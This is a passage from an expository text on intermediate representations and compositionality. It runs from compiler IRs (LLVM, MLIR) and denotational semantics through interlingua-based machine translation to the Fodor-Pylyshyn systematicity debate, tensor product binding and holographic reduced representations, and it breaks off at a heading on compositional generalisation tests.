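The best-known success is LLVM, a set of compiler components that dates from December 2000. Chris Lattner's chapter on its design, *LLVM*, describes three stages. A front end checks the source code for errors and translates it into LLVM's intermediate representation, LLVM IR. An optimiser then improves the program, and a back end turns it into machine code.

The optimiser is where the shared middle helps most, because a programmer can write an improvement once for every language and every machine. These two lines of LLVM IR double a number and then subtract the original:

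```
%tmp = mul i32 %c, 2
%r   = sub i32 %tmp, %c
```

LLVM has a rule for the pattern (X*2) − X, so the optimiser replaces %r with %c wherever the program uses it. The rule applies whether the program began as C or Haskell. The label i32 marks a 32-bit integer. The type matters because such identities can fail for floating-point numbers. For example, X − X is 0 for every integer, but infinity minus infinity is not 0 in floating-point arithmetic. Types also let LLVM check between optimisation steps that the code is still well formed, which is useful when there are many steps. As of LLVM 2.8, a C compiler built on it ran 67 steps at its highest optimisation setting.

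Lattner lists the division of labour as another benefit. Someone who knows how to parse a programming language may know little about processors, and a fixed interface between parsing and the processor-specific work means they don't need to.

That interface has to contain everything the later stages need. The LLVM IR holds everything the optimiser needs, and programmers can save it as a text file and feed it in again. Lattner contrasts this with GCC, an older compiler that also had a shared middle stage. When GCC's back end produced debugging information, it read the tree that the front end had built from the source code, so anyone writing a new front end had to know about that tree too. By LLVM's standard, later stages read only the intermediate representation. This standard is hard for a neural network to meet, because a structure could be present in the hidden states while later layers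 get the same information by another route.

LLVM achieved only part of what UNCOL was meant to do. Its IR is close to machine code, and *MLIR* (Lattner, Amini and colleagues, 2020) describes it as roughly "C with vectors". A loop in the source code becomes labels and jumps, so an optimiser has to recover the loop before rearranging it, and this recovery is unreliable. The designers of Swift, Rust and Julia each built another intermediate representation above LLVM IR to keep information from the source code for longer.

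MLIR is a toolkit for building these extra levels. Its users define their own sets of operations, called dialects, and translate a program from one dialect to the next in small steps. A compiler for machine learning can have a dialect in which multiplying two matrices is one operation, another in which it is three nested loops, and a third that is close to machine code. The program keeps each piece of structure until no later step needs it.

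Lattner (2025) reports in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* that by 2025 nearly every major AI software stack contained MLIR, but that its AI dialects are contested and incomplete, and companies have built competing systems on them. Lattner runs a company that competes in this market, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he is criticising a project he started. Programmers now share the tools for building intermediate representations more widely than they share any single representation.

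### Meanings for programs

Once a compiler has a tree, it needs rules for turning the tree into code. In syntax-directed translation, which Edgar Irons used for an ALGOL 60 compiler in 1961, each grammar rule has a matching rule for producing output. Take a simple machine that keeps numbers in a stack. "Push" puts a number on top, "load" puts a variable's value on top, and "add" replaces the top two numbers with their sum. Three rules are enough for sums:

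- code(n) = push n, for a number n
- code(x) = load x, for a variable x
- code(e₁ + e₂) = code(e₁), then code(e₂), then add

The code for "x + 3" is therefore "load x, push 3, add". This satisfies Montague's condition, with pieces of machine code in place of meanings.

But these rules do not establish that the code is right. For that we need an account of what a program means apart from any machine. Dana Scott and Christopher Strachey gave one around 1970, which we now call denotational semantics. Let a state $s$ be a record of the value of every variable. The meaning of an expression, written $[\![e]\!]$, is a function from states to numbers:

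$$[\![n]\!](s)=n,\qquad [\![x]\!](s)=s(x),\qquad [\![e_1+e_2]\!](s)=[\![e_1]\!](s)+[\![e_2]\!](s).$$

The meaning of a command is a function from states to states. To run $c_1$ and then $c_2$, we apply one function after the other, so $[\![c_1;c_2]\!](s)=[\![c_2]\!]([\![c_1]\!](s))$.

Loops are harder. "While b do c" means the same as "if b, then do c and run the whole loop again; otherwise stop". But this explains the loop by mentioning the loop, so it doesn't build the meaning of the whole out of the meanings of $b$ and $c$. Scott's solution was to define an operation $F$ that takes any guess $f$ at the loop's meaning and returns a better one:

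$$F(f)(s)=\begin{cases} f([\![c]\!](s)) & \text{if } [\![b]\!](s) \text{ is true}\\ s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The meaning of the loop is the limit of a sequence of guesses. The first guess gives no answer for any state, and each later guess comes from applying $F$ to the previous one. For the loop "while x > 0 do x := x − 1", applying $F$ once gives the right answer when x is 0 or less, the next application also covers x = 1, the next x = 2, and so on. The limit is the least defined function that $F$ leaves unchanged. The definition is compositional because $F$ is built from $[\![b]\!]$ and $[\![c]\!]$ alone. For a loop that never ends, such as "while true do nothing", every guess is correctly undefined for all states.

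This lets us prove things about every program at once, by induction on structure. For example, we can prove that running code(e) in state $s$ puts the number $[\![e]\!](s)$ on top of the stack and leaves everything below it unchanged. The claim clearly holds for single numbers and variables. If it holds for $e_1$ and $e_2$, then running code(e₁) puts the value of $e_1$ on the stack, running code(e₂) puts the value of $e_2$ above it, and "add" replaces the two with their sum, which is $[\![e_1+e_2]\!](s)$ by definition. So the claim also holds for $e_1+e_2$. Every expression is built from numbers and variables in finitely many steps, so the claim holds for every expression.

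John McCarthy and James Painter published a proof of this kind in 1967, for a compiler of arithmetic expressions. The inductive step works because the value of a sum depends only on the values of its parts. If it depended on anything else, such as how the parts were spelled, the assumption about $e_1$ and $e_2$ would be too weak to finish the proof. The same property is why an optimiser can replace any piece of a program with another that has the same meaning without examining the rest of the program.

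### Translating through a shared meaning

The counting argument is stronger for human languages, because each one can be both a source and a target. Nine languages form 9 × 8 = 72 directed pairs, counting Dutch to English and English to Dutch separately. A system that translates through a shared representation of meaning, called an interlingua, needs only 18 modules: nine analysers, which translate into the interlingua, and nine generators, which translate out of it. After 1986 the European Community had nine official languages and a research project, Eurotra, that aimed to cover all 72 pairs.

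Eurotra nevertheless used a different design, called transfer. The system analyses the source sentence, converts the result into a similar structure for the target language, and generates a sentence from that. Transfer still needs a conversion module for each of the 72 pairs, as well as the 18 analysers and generators. Eurotra's designers hoped that a thorough analysis would keep each conversion module small.

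The French researcher Bernard Vauquois drew the options as a triangle in 1968:

```
               interlingua
                /      \
    meaning    /  --->  \    meaning
              /          \
    syntax   /   ----->   \   syntax
            /              \
    words  /    ------->    \  words
        source            target
```

In the Vauquois triangle, the left side represents analysis of the source text, and the right side represents generation of the translation. The arrows between them represent transfer, which converts a source-language representation into a target-language one. More abstract analysis leaves less for transfer to do, and at the top of the triangle no transfer is needed because both languages share the same representation.

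The Dutch sentence "Ik zwem graag" illustrates the choice. A word-by-word system would produce something like "I swim gladly". A syntactic transfer system could have a rule that translates a verb with the adverb "graag" as "like to" followed by the verb, which gives "I like to swim". An interlingual system needs no such Dutch-to-English rule, but its Dutch and English analysers must assign both sentences the same representation, even though the Dutch sentence expresses the liking with an adverb and the English one with a verb.

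*Interlingua Design for TRANSLATOR* (Nirenburg, Raskin and Tucker, 1985) describes the interlingua as an artificial language designed to capture the various types of meaning in the source text. Designers had to decide what its vocabulary and grammar should be. *PANGLOSS* (Language Industry Monitor, 1993) still called an interlingua-based system "a fascinating but elusive goal".

### Rosetta

The Rosetta project at Philips applied Montague's principle directly to this problem. Jan Landsbergen and his colleagues had earlier worked there on PHLIQA, a program that answered English questions from a database. Its grammar first produced a hybrid of logic and syntax, which a later stage turned into a proper logical expression. Landsbergen (1989) recalls in *The Rosetta Project* that the team found this unsatisfactory because the status of the hybrid was unclear. They wanted a fully compositional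 grammar, and Montague's work offered a model.

Landsbergen (1982), in *Machine Translation Based on Logically Isomorphic Montague Grammars*, illustrates the method with "the Italian girl". One rule of the English grammar puts an adjective before a noun, and another adds "the". The Italian grammar has two corresponding rules, which look quite different. One puts the adjective after the noun and adjusts its ending to the noun's gender and number, and the other adds an article that also agrees with the noun. Each pair of rules has the same effect on meaning, so the two phrases have the same derivation once we replace the words and rules with their meanings (the names here are descriptive, where Landsbergen used numbers):

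```
the Italian girl       DEFINITE( MODIFY( ITALIAN, GIRL ) )
la ragazza italiana    DEFINITE( MODIFY( ITALIAN, GIRL ) )
```

This derivation is Rosetta's intermediate representation. To translate, the program works out how the English grammar could have built the phrase, replaces each English rule and word with its Italian counterpart, and applies the Italian rules. If $T$ is the translation, $R$ an English rule and $R'$ its Italian counterpart, then $T(R(a,b))=R'(T(a),T(b))$. This is Montague's equation with Italian phrases in place of meanings. Hendriks and Huijsen formalize this in *Completeness of Compositional Translation* and model Rosetta as a transfer system, so transfer and interlingua are less distinct than the triangle suggests.

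Landsbergen did not use logical formulas as the interlingua because every meaning has infinitely many equivalent formulas. A Dutch analyser might produce the formula for "there is no kitten that does not sleep", while the English generator is built for the formula for "for every kitten, it sleeps". The generator would have to recognise every equivalent version, and for a rich logic no algorithm can always tell whether two formulas are equivalent. Restricting which formulas the analysers may produce would avoid this problem, but it would still mean coordinating the grammars, only less openly. Formulas also lose information about how the source expressed its meaning, which a translator often needs.

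Rosetta's coverage was modest. The 1981 version handled very small fragments of Dutch, English and Italian. About two people worked on the project until 1985, and about ten after that. By 1989 Rosetta3 could translate short sentences and phrases from Dutch into English and Spanish, and Landsbergen expected its dictionaries to reach about 5,000 frequent words that year. The team chose its constructions from a list rather than from a corpus of real texts. The program returned every translation that its grammar allowed, since picking the best one takes knowledge of the world and of the context.

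Landsbergen also acknowledged that the interlingua was not universal. It covered a specific set of languages and had to include every distinction of meaning that any of them needed. Swedish, for example, has different words for a mother's brother and a father's brother. Adding Swedish would have forced the English analyser to give "uncle" two meanings, even when translating into Dutch, which needs only one. The Dutch grammar already had a special rule for "graag" because of English "like", a rule that translation into German would presumably not have required. The nine analysers and nine generators in the counting argument are therefore not independent, and adding a tenth language requires more than writing two new modules.

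### From a question to a query

Programs that answered questions from a database had an easier task, because the database already specified which things existed and which properties they had. William Woods and his colleagues built LUNAR in the early 1970s so that geologists could ask questions in English about rock samples from the Apollo missions. The program parsed each question, translated the parse into a formal query, and ran the query on the database.

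Take the question "Which breccias contain olivine?" (a breccia is a rock made of broken fragments, and olivine is a mineral). The parser finds the structure:

```
[ [which breccias] [contain olivine] ]
```

Rules of meaning then turn this into a query, which in a simplified form of Woods's notation looks like this:

```
FOR EVERY X / BRECCIA : CONTAIN(X, OLIVINE) ; PRINT(X)
```

The query is an instruction to go through every X in the class of breccias, keep those that pass the test after the colon, and do what follows the semicolon. "Breccias" supplies the class, "contain olivine" the test, and "which" the loop and the printing. Suppose the database has three samples: sample 1 is a breccia with olivine, sample 2 is a breccia without it, and sample 3 is a basalt with it. The loop skips sample 3 because it isn't a breccia, and sample 2 fails the test, so the program prints "sample 1". If the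 geologist asks "How many breccias contain olivine?", only the part that came from "which" changes. The program counts the samples that pass and answers "1".

Geologists tried LUNAR at a conference in 1971. Woods reported that it handled 78 percent of their 111 requests, and that this rose to about 90 percent after his team corrected small errors such as dictionary mistakes. That was a good result for users who had not studied the system, although they asked about only one subject, which the designers knew in advance.

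The query has many of the advantages of LLVM IR. A person can read it to see how the program interpreted the question, the database can run it without processing English, and developers could add a French parser and keep the rest of the program. These advantages depend on having a small set of predicates such as CONTAIN, which nobody has for language in general.

### Could one vocabulary cover all meanings?

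Roger Schank tried to supply such a stock in conceptual dependency, a theory he developed from the late 1960s. He proposed that about a dozen primitive acts underlie ordinary verbs of action. One of them, ATRANS, is the transfer of possession. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary received a book from John" have the same representation, an ATRANS of a book from John to Mary. The representation of "John sold Mary a book" contains two ATRANSes, one of the book from John to Mary and one of money from Mary to John.

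The primitives again reduce the number of rules a programmer has to write. A program should infer from any of these sentences that Mary now has the book. With the primitives, a programmer writes this inference once for ATRANS instead of separately for "give", "receive", "sell", "lend" and so on. But the primitives are very coarse. "Walk" and "run" both become PTRANS, a change of physical location, and any difference between them has to be recorded in additional notes. Other researchers chose other primitives, and no experiment could show which list was correct.

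Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which Laura Banarescu and colleagues introduced in 2013, was less ambitious about vocabulary and larger in scale. It takes most of its predicates from an existing dictionary of English verb senses. "The boy wants to go" becomes:

```
(w / want-01
   :ARG0 (b / boy)
   :ARG1 (g / go-01
            :ARG0 b))
```

ARG0 is roughly the one who acts, and ARG1 is what the action concerns. The letter b appears twice because the boy is both the one who wants and the one who would go, which the English sentence only implies. "The boy wanted to go" gets the same graph because AMR leaves out tense.

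Banarescu and colleagues wrote that AMR is heavily biased towards English and is not an interlingua. They also deliberately took no position on how to derive the graph from the words, so AMR is an intermediate representation without a compositional account. Most designers in this period wanted both, but either is possible without the other. Montague's direct interpretation of English, for example, was compositional but used no intermediate formula.

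### Why designed representations lost ground

Coverage was the most obvious difficulty. Canada's Météo system began translating weather bulletins into French in 1977 and did so for years, but such bulletins use a small vocabulary and very regular sentences. Ordinary text contains names, idioms, errors and constructions that no grammar writer thought of, and a system that requires a complete analysis may produce nothing for a sentence that its rules don't quite cover.

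Mistakes also accumulated. If each of four stages is independently right 95 percent of the time, all four are right only about 81 percent of the time ($0.95^4\approx 0.81$). A later stage usually can't repair an early mistake because the clean interface that worked so well in LLVM also removes access to the original sentence. Designers could pass on several analyses instead of one, as Rosetta did, but five ambiguities with two readings each give 32 combinations.

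Researchers could replace handwritten rules with a trained parser, but then somebody had to annotate the training data. For the 2020 release of the AMR corpus, trained annotators had to turn about 59,000 sentences into graphs. By contrast, translations already exist in large quantities because parliaments and companies pay for them anyway, and nobody has to agree on how to write the meaning of each sentence in an artificial notation.

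Statistical translation took advantage of this. In 1990 Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM described a system that learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French. For a French sentence $f$, it looks for the English sentence $e$ that maximises

$$P(e)\times P(f\mid e).$$

The system estimates $P(e)$, how likely the English sentence is, from English text, and $P(f\mid e)$, how likely the French is as its translation, from the paired sentences. It uses no logical form or interlingua. Hutchins (1993) reviewed the field in *Latest Developments in Machine Translation Technology*, subtitled "Beginning a New Era in MT Research". Six years earlier, approaches from the late 1970s had still dominated.

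Philipp Koehn, Franz Josef Och and Daniel Marcu reported in 2003 that a statistical system translated better when it learned translations of short word sequences instead of single words. Translation got worse when they allowed only sequences that form a syntactic constituent. That restriction excludes pairs such as the German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") and "there is", neither of which is a constituent. So the best units for a translation system at that time weren't the ones a grammar would have supplied, though this doesn't refute compositionality as a claim about meaning.

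Neural networks removed most of what was left of the translation pipeline. From 2014 researchers trained single networks to translate whole sentences, adjusting every part of the network to improve the final output. In a traditional pipeline, a developer might train the parser to agree with human annotators, whether or not that helped the translation. In 2016 Google reported that, in a human comparison on isolated simple sentences, its neural system made about 60 percent fewer errors than its phrase-based one.

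These results show that good translation does not require a hand-designed intermediate representation. A network might still learn one of its own, such as an internal interlingua or a series of stages like those of the old pipeline.

### Where they remain in use

Designed representations are still standard wherever another program has to execute or check the result. LLVM's maintainers released eight updates to version 22.1 between March and June 2026 (release list beside the announcement of the LLVM Foundation's *2025 US LLVM Developers' Meeting*, 2025). The MLIR project's list of users includes OpenXLA, which compiles machine learning models, and Triton, a language for programming graphics processors. NVIDIA has built an MLIR-based representation called CUDA Tile IR, in which programmers specify operations on blocks of data and leave the scheduling to the compiler. So the language models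 that replaced the designed pipeline run on code compiled through several designed representations.

A person can now ask a database a question in English and have a language model write the query in SQL, the usual database language. LUNAR had a similar arrangement, but used a parser and rules of meaning instead of a trained model. The database may translate the query again before running it. LingoDB, another project on MLIR's list, takes queries through several dialects.

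In mathematics, proof assistants such as Lean provide a formal language in which a small program can check every step of a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, searches for proofs in Lean, so the checker rejects any invalid step, however the system produced it. But people first translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, and a database can reject a query that names a missing column, but neither check establishes that the formal version means the same as the original English.

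## Can a vector represent a structured sentence?

Trees, formulas and lists of instructions have visible parts. A neural network's states are lists of numbers, and it isn't obvious how a list of numbers could have a subject and an object. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks cannot explain how people think, except as hardware for an ordinary symbol-processing machine. Other researchers later found several ways to encode a sentence as a vector. These encodings work, so one premise of the argument is false. But the argument is also about why minds are systematic, which an encoding alone doesn't settle.

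### A dilemma for neural networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that excite and inhibit one another. They compared it with what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on symbols.

Suppose a machine has to infer A from "A and B". A Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule covers "C and D". A simple network might instead have a unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", with a connection through which the first excites the second. The first unit has no parts corresponding to those of its label, and the network would run exactly as before if we swapped the labels. An inference from "C and D" would need new units and a new connection.

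The argument then goes as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Nobody can think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The states of a network have no such parts. They are related only by which states cause which.
4. So a network cannot explain systematicity, unless someone uses it to build a Classical machine. In that case the Classical machine does the explaining.

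The last step is a dilemma. According to *Systematicity redux*, connectionism either fails to explain systematicity and is inadequate, or explains it by implementing a symbol system and is no alternative to one. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement a symbol system, and pointed out that a VAX, a common computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch at thresholds. Implementing a symbol system is a problem only for connectionism as a rival theory of the mind, and would still show that a network can have compositional structure.

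Premise 1 is an empirical claim, which Fodor and Pylyshyn supported mostly with examples. They bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which a square is larger than a triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They also thought that anyone who would infer "John went to the store" from a sentence listing two or four people who went, including John, would also infer it from one listing three. These examples are convincing, though recombinations such as "tall car" are less so. The argument only requires thought to be systematic on the whole, since a network of unrelated units could have gaps anywhere.

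The explanation in premise 2 also requires the parts to keep roughly the same meaning when they move from one sentence to another. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, doubted this. He suggested that comparing "can with coffee" to "can without coffee" would give a different representation of coffee than comparing "man with coffee" to "man without coffee". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" means something slightly different each time, it is hard to see why the conclusion has to follow. That seems right, but a code could still vary with context as long as the part the inference depends on stays the same.

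### The binding problem

Premise 3 drew the most direct reply. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations. All such attempts face the binding problem of how to record which word plays which role.

The simplest way to combine word vectors is to add them. Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (0, 3). Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both equal (2, 4) plus the vector for "chase", so the sum can show who took part but not who chased whom.

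One remedy is to have a separate feature for each word in each role, such as "John-as-subject" and "Mary-as-object". Fodor and Pylyshyn considered this and found that it fails once a sentence has two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would have the features John-subject, Bill-subject, loves, hates, Mary-object and Sally-object. "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally" would have the same features. We could add more specific features, such as "subject of a loving of Mary", but then we would need about as many features as there are sentences. And if "John-subject" and "John-object" are both primitive, they are no more related than any other two features. So a system could have one without the other, which leaves systematicity unexplained.

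They concluded that the features would need internal structure, and that nobody had shown how to provide this structure in a network without building a Classical system.

### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how. He gives one vector to each word, or filler, and another to each role. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a grid of products called the tensor product and written $f\otimes r$. The code for a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

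$$f_1\otimes r_1 + f_2\otimes r_2 + \cdots$$

Let "subject" be (1, 0) and "object" be (0, 1). For "cats chase dogs", leaving out the verb because it would add the same binding to both sentences, we get

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{cats}\,\otimes\,\text{subject}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dogs}\,\otimes\,\text{object}}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

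For "dogs chase cats" we get

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences now have different codes, although both codes use the same four vectors.

To find out who did the chasing, we multiply the matrix by the vector for "subject":

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{cats}.$$

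This is called unbinding. Multiplying by "object" gives (0, 3), which is "dogs". It works because each filler is multiplied by the dot product of its own role with the role we ask about. The dot product of "subject" with itself is 1, and with "object" it is 0, so asking about "subject" returns "cats" unchanged and removes "dogs". Unbinding with the role vectors themselves is therefore exact when they have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

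When the vectors are not at right angles, the result includes some of the other items. For example, we can run the same code backwards to find which role "cats" fills. Multiplying the matrix from the left by "cats", (2, 1), gives (5, 3), which is five parts "subject" and three parts "object". "Object" appears because the dot product of "cats" and "dogs" is 3, not 0. We can get exactly (1, 0), or "subject", by multiplying by (0.5, 0) instead, because its dot product with "cats" is 1 and with "dogs" is 0. Smolensky proved that such a vector exists for every role in a structure as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-number role vectors can therefore keep only two roles perfectly apart, and a separate role for the verb would need a third number. The same reasoning applies to fillers.

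A network can also use more roles than this and accept some errors. Smolensky calculated what happens if role vectors of length 1 point in random directions in $N$ dimensions. On average, each of the other bindings intrudes with a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(N-1)}}.$$

For $N=100$ this is about 0.08, so at around 13 bindings the intrusions would add up to the size of the right answer. He considered the estimate very conservative, because intrusions can be positive or negative and partly cancel. Superposition in the modern sense similarly increases capacity but adds interference.

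Two clauses still cause trouble if they share one set of roles. For "cats chase dogs and mice fear owls", the code contains (cats + mice) ⊗ subject and (dogs + owls) ⊗ object, and so does the code for "cats chase owls and mice fear dogs". This is the problem of John, Mary, Bill and Sally again. Smolensky's method can solve it by giving roles a structure of their own. "Cats" is the subject of the first clause, so its binding becomes

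$$\text{cats}\otimes\text{subject}\otimes\text{first clause}.$$

With two numbers in each vector, this is a block of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 numbers. Each further level of nesting multiplies the size by the length of a role vector, so if word vectors have $d$ numbers and role vectors have $r$, a word at depth $k$ takes $d\times r^k$ numbers. Fodor and Pylyshyn give an example of a nested sentence that anyone can follow, which starts with "this is the dog that chased the cat", goes on to the rat that the cat ate and the house where the rat lived, and ends with "that Jack built". "Jack" is in the fifth clause down. With 300 numbers per word, 10 per role and only one role per clause, its binding would take 300 × 10⁵ = 30 million numbers.

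In return, the network can operate on a structure as a whole. Smolensky proved that for a binary tree, multiplying its code by one fixed matrix gives the code for its left branch, whatever the branch contains. Another matrix gives the right branch, and joining two trees into a larger one is also a linear operation. So a network could extract a clause from a sentence in one step, without first decoding the individual words.

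### Codes of fixed size

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, which he proposed in the early 1990s, avoid the growth in size. They combine filler and role by circular convolution, which returns a vector of the same length as its inputs. For a filler $f$ and a role $r$ of three numbers each, the result $c$ is

$$\begin{aligned}c_0&=r_0f_0+r_1f_2+r_2f_1\\ c_1&=r_0f_1+r_1f_0+r_2f_2\\ c_2&=r_0f_2+r_1f_1+r_2f_0.\end{aligned}$$

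These are the nine products from the tensor product, added in groups of three. Three numbers generally can't preserve all the information in nine, so unbinding becomes approximate.

For example, pad the earlier vectors to make "cats" (2, 1, 0) and "dogs" (0, 3, 0), and let "subject" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Binding "cats" to "subject" gives (1.2, 2.2, 0.8). To unbind, we compute

$$d_k=r_0c_k+r_1c_{k+1}+r_2c_{k+2},$$

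where the subscripts start again from 0 after 2. This gives (2.48, 1.96, 1.44), when the right answer is (2, 1, 0). The system then needs a clean-up memory, a list of all the vectors it knows, from which it picks the closest one. Here the result is at a distance of 1.8 from "cats" and 3.1 from "dogs", so it picks "cats". Three dimensions are far too few in practice. Plate used long random vectors, often with hundreds of numbers, for which the errors are much smaller compared with the signal.

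A bound pair's vector is no longer than a word's, so a whole clause can serve as a filler in a larger sentence. But noise increases with every binding in the sum and every level of nesting. To recover a clause cleanly, a system must also keep that clause in its clean-up memory. Circular convolution also gives the same result whatever the order of its inputs, so "the subject of the object" and "the object of the subject" get the same code unless the designer distinguishes them, for example by shuffling the numbers in one input.

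No vector of fixed length and limited precision can hold structures of unlimited size. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from productivity is related: we can give a Turing machine more tape without changing the machine, but adding units to a network changes its connections. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had already answered this kind of argument by saying that people have limits too, and can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that the sentence about the house that Jack built is just as recursive but easy to understand. It is therefore reasonable to want a model of human understanding to perform gradually worse as structures grow, but the decline also has to depend on the right features of the sentence.

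### Containing parts and being able to recover them

Tensor products show that a vector can encode who did what to whom, but this leaves open whether the result is a Classical representation. *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) distinguishes two ways in which a representation can have parts. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains a token of each part, as "P & Q" contains "P". Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable processes for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole.

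Van Gelder's example is a code that the logician Kurt Gödel used to turn formulas into numbers. Suppose that the negation sign "~" has the number 3 and the letter "P" has the number 5. The formula "~P" then gets the number

$$2^3\times 3^5=1944.$$

Anybody can recover the parts by factoring 1944 and reading off the exponents. Yet the numeral "1944" contains neither a 3 nor a 5.

Van Gelder classed tensor products as functional, but whether they are functional depends on the role vectors. In the matrix for "cats chase dogs" above, the left column is (2, 1) and the right column is (0, 3), so the code is the two word vectors side by side. Many early networks placed vectors side by side like this. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English text, took in seven letters at a time and had a separate group of units for each position.

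Now choose different role vectors, with "subject" as (0.6, 0.8) and "object" as (0.8, −0.6). These also have length 1 and are at right angles, but the code for "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each number in a word's vector is now spread across two entries of this matrix, and neither word vector appears as a row or column. Multiplying the matrix by (0.6, 0.8) still gives (2, 1), and multiplying it by (0.8, −0.6) gives (0, 3), which recovers both word vectors exactly.

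A network can also learn a functional code. Jordan Pollack trained one to compress each sequence into a single pattern of activity and then unpack it in the right order. According to van Gelder, careful analysis of the patterns found nothing that could count as a token of an element of the sequence.

This challenges the second half of the dilemma. Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted that the parts of a Classical representation correspond to physical parts of the brain state. By that standard, a network that uses the second matrix has compositional representations without being a Classical machine, so they could not dismiss it as mere implementation. If we instead drop the requirement of physical parts and call any system with the right structure Classical, the network does implement a Classical system, but the Classical theory becomes a much weaker claim about the brain.

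### Are the recovered parts causes?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. On the Classical theory, whenever "A and B" is on the machine's tape, "A" is there too and can affect what the machine does. In a distributed tensor product, the matrix entries are there, but the vector for "cats" is not. They argued that something that isn't there can't cause anything, so Smolensky's constituents cannot explain why thought is systematic, even though somebody could recover them.

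This is a good objection to treating an encoding as an explanation by itself. If no later part of the network unbinds the subject, the fact that it could be unbound doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Probes have the same weakness, because they show that information can be decoded from a vector but not that the network uses it.

The objection is less convincing when the network does use the roles. We can change the subject from "cats" to "dogs" by adding (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to the code:

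$$\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1.6\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1.2&-1.6\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4.2&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Unbinding either role now gives (0, 3), so the code stands for "dogs chase dogs". If the network's behaviour changes to match, then the word filling the subject role affects what the network does, which makes it a cause in the sense that interventions test. Fodor and McLaughlin used a stricter sense, in which a cause has to be a separate physical token. It isn't clear why an explanation of behaviour should need that.

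### What guarantees systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that showing a network can be systematic doesn't explain why all minds are systematic, because engineers can just as easily wire up an unsystematic network with the same architecture. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already written that a connectionist who simply stipulates that minds are systematic must also specify a mechanism that enforces this systematicity.

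Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in the late 1990s that Classical systems don't meet this standard either. Imagine a symbol system with these rules:

```
Sentence → Agent loves Patient
Agent    → John
Patient  → the girl
```

It builds "John loves the girl" out of parts, and its processes can be as sensitive to structure as we like. But it cannot produce "the girl loves John" unless we assume that the same noun phrases can fill both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation makes this assumption by treating "John" and "the girl" as members of one category. They cite evidence that children never go through a stage of treating subjects and objects as different kinds of phrase. This supports the assumption for people, but symbolic architecture doesn't require it. A connectionist can likewise assume that any filler vector may combine with any role vector.

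So the two kinds of system are more evenly matched than premise 2 suggests. Both can be systematic, and both need something further, such as evolution, learning or a designer, to make them so.

Tensor products do enforce a little systematicity if the rest of the network is linear. Give "cats" and "dogs" the subject role and "sleep" and "run" the verb role. The codes then satisfy

$$\text{code(dogs run)}=\text{code(dogs sleep)}+\text{code(cats run)}-\text{code(cats sleep)}.$$

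A linear network's response to "dogs run" therefore follows from its responses to the other three sentences, even if it was never trained on "dogs run". Smolensky presents this as a limit on memory, because such a network can't store four unrelated responses to these four sentences. It couldn't learn that one of them is an idiom, for instance. A network with non-linear units can store unrelated responses, but then its response to "dogs run" is no longer guaranteed to follow from the other three.

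Whether a network would learn to be systematic was a separate question. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, argued that the common types of network, as researchers then used them, could not demonstrate strong systematicity, which is roughly the ability to handle familiar words in grammatical positions where they never appeared in training. He also argued that the choice between concatenative and functional compositionality was not the critical issue. Smolensky had designed his codes by hand because he doubted that the learning methods of 1990 were powerful enough for a network to find its own representation of sentences. He added that even if a network did find one, someone would still have to work out how the representation worked.

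## Do neural networks generalise to new combinations of familiar parts?

From 2017, researchers tested again for strong systematicity, using larger networks and purpose-built datasets. Networks trained between 2017 and 2020 mostly failed these tests. Language models have since passed them, along with much harder ones, but it is hard to tell which combinations are new to a model whose training text covers most of the web.

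Tests of compositional generalisation check whether a network behaves correctly on new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training. Researchers generate examples from known rules and hold some combinations back for the test, while keeping every part in the training data. If training includes "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", the test can include "jump twice", which a network will fail if it has only stored its training examples.

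### SCAN

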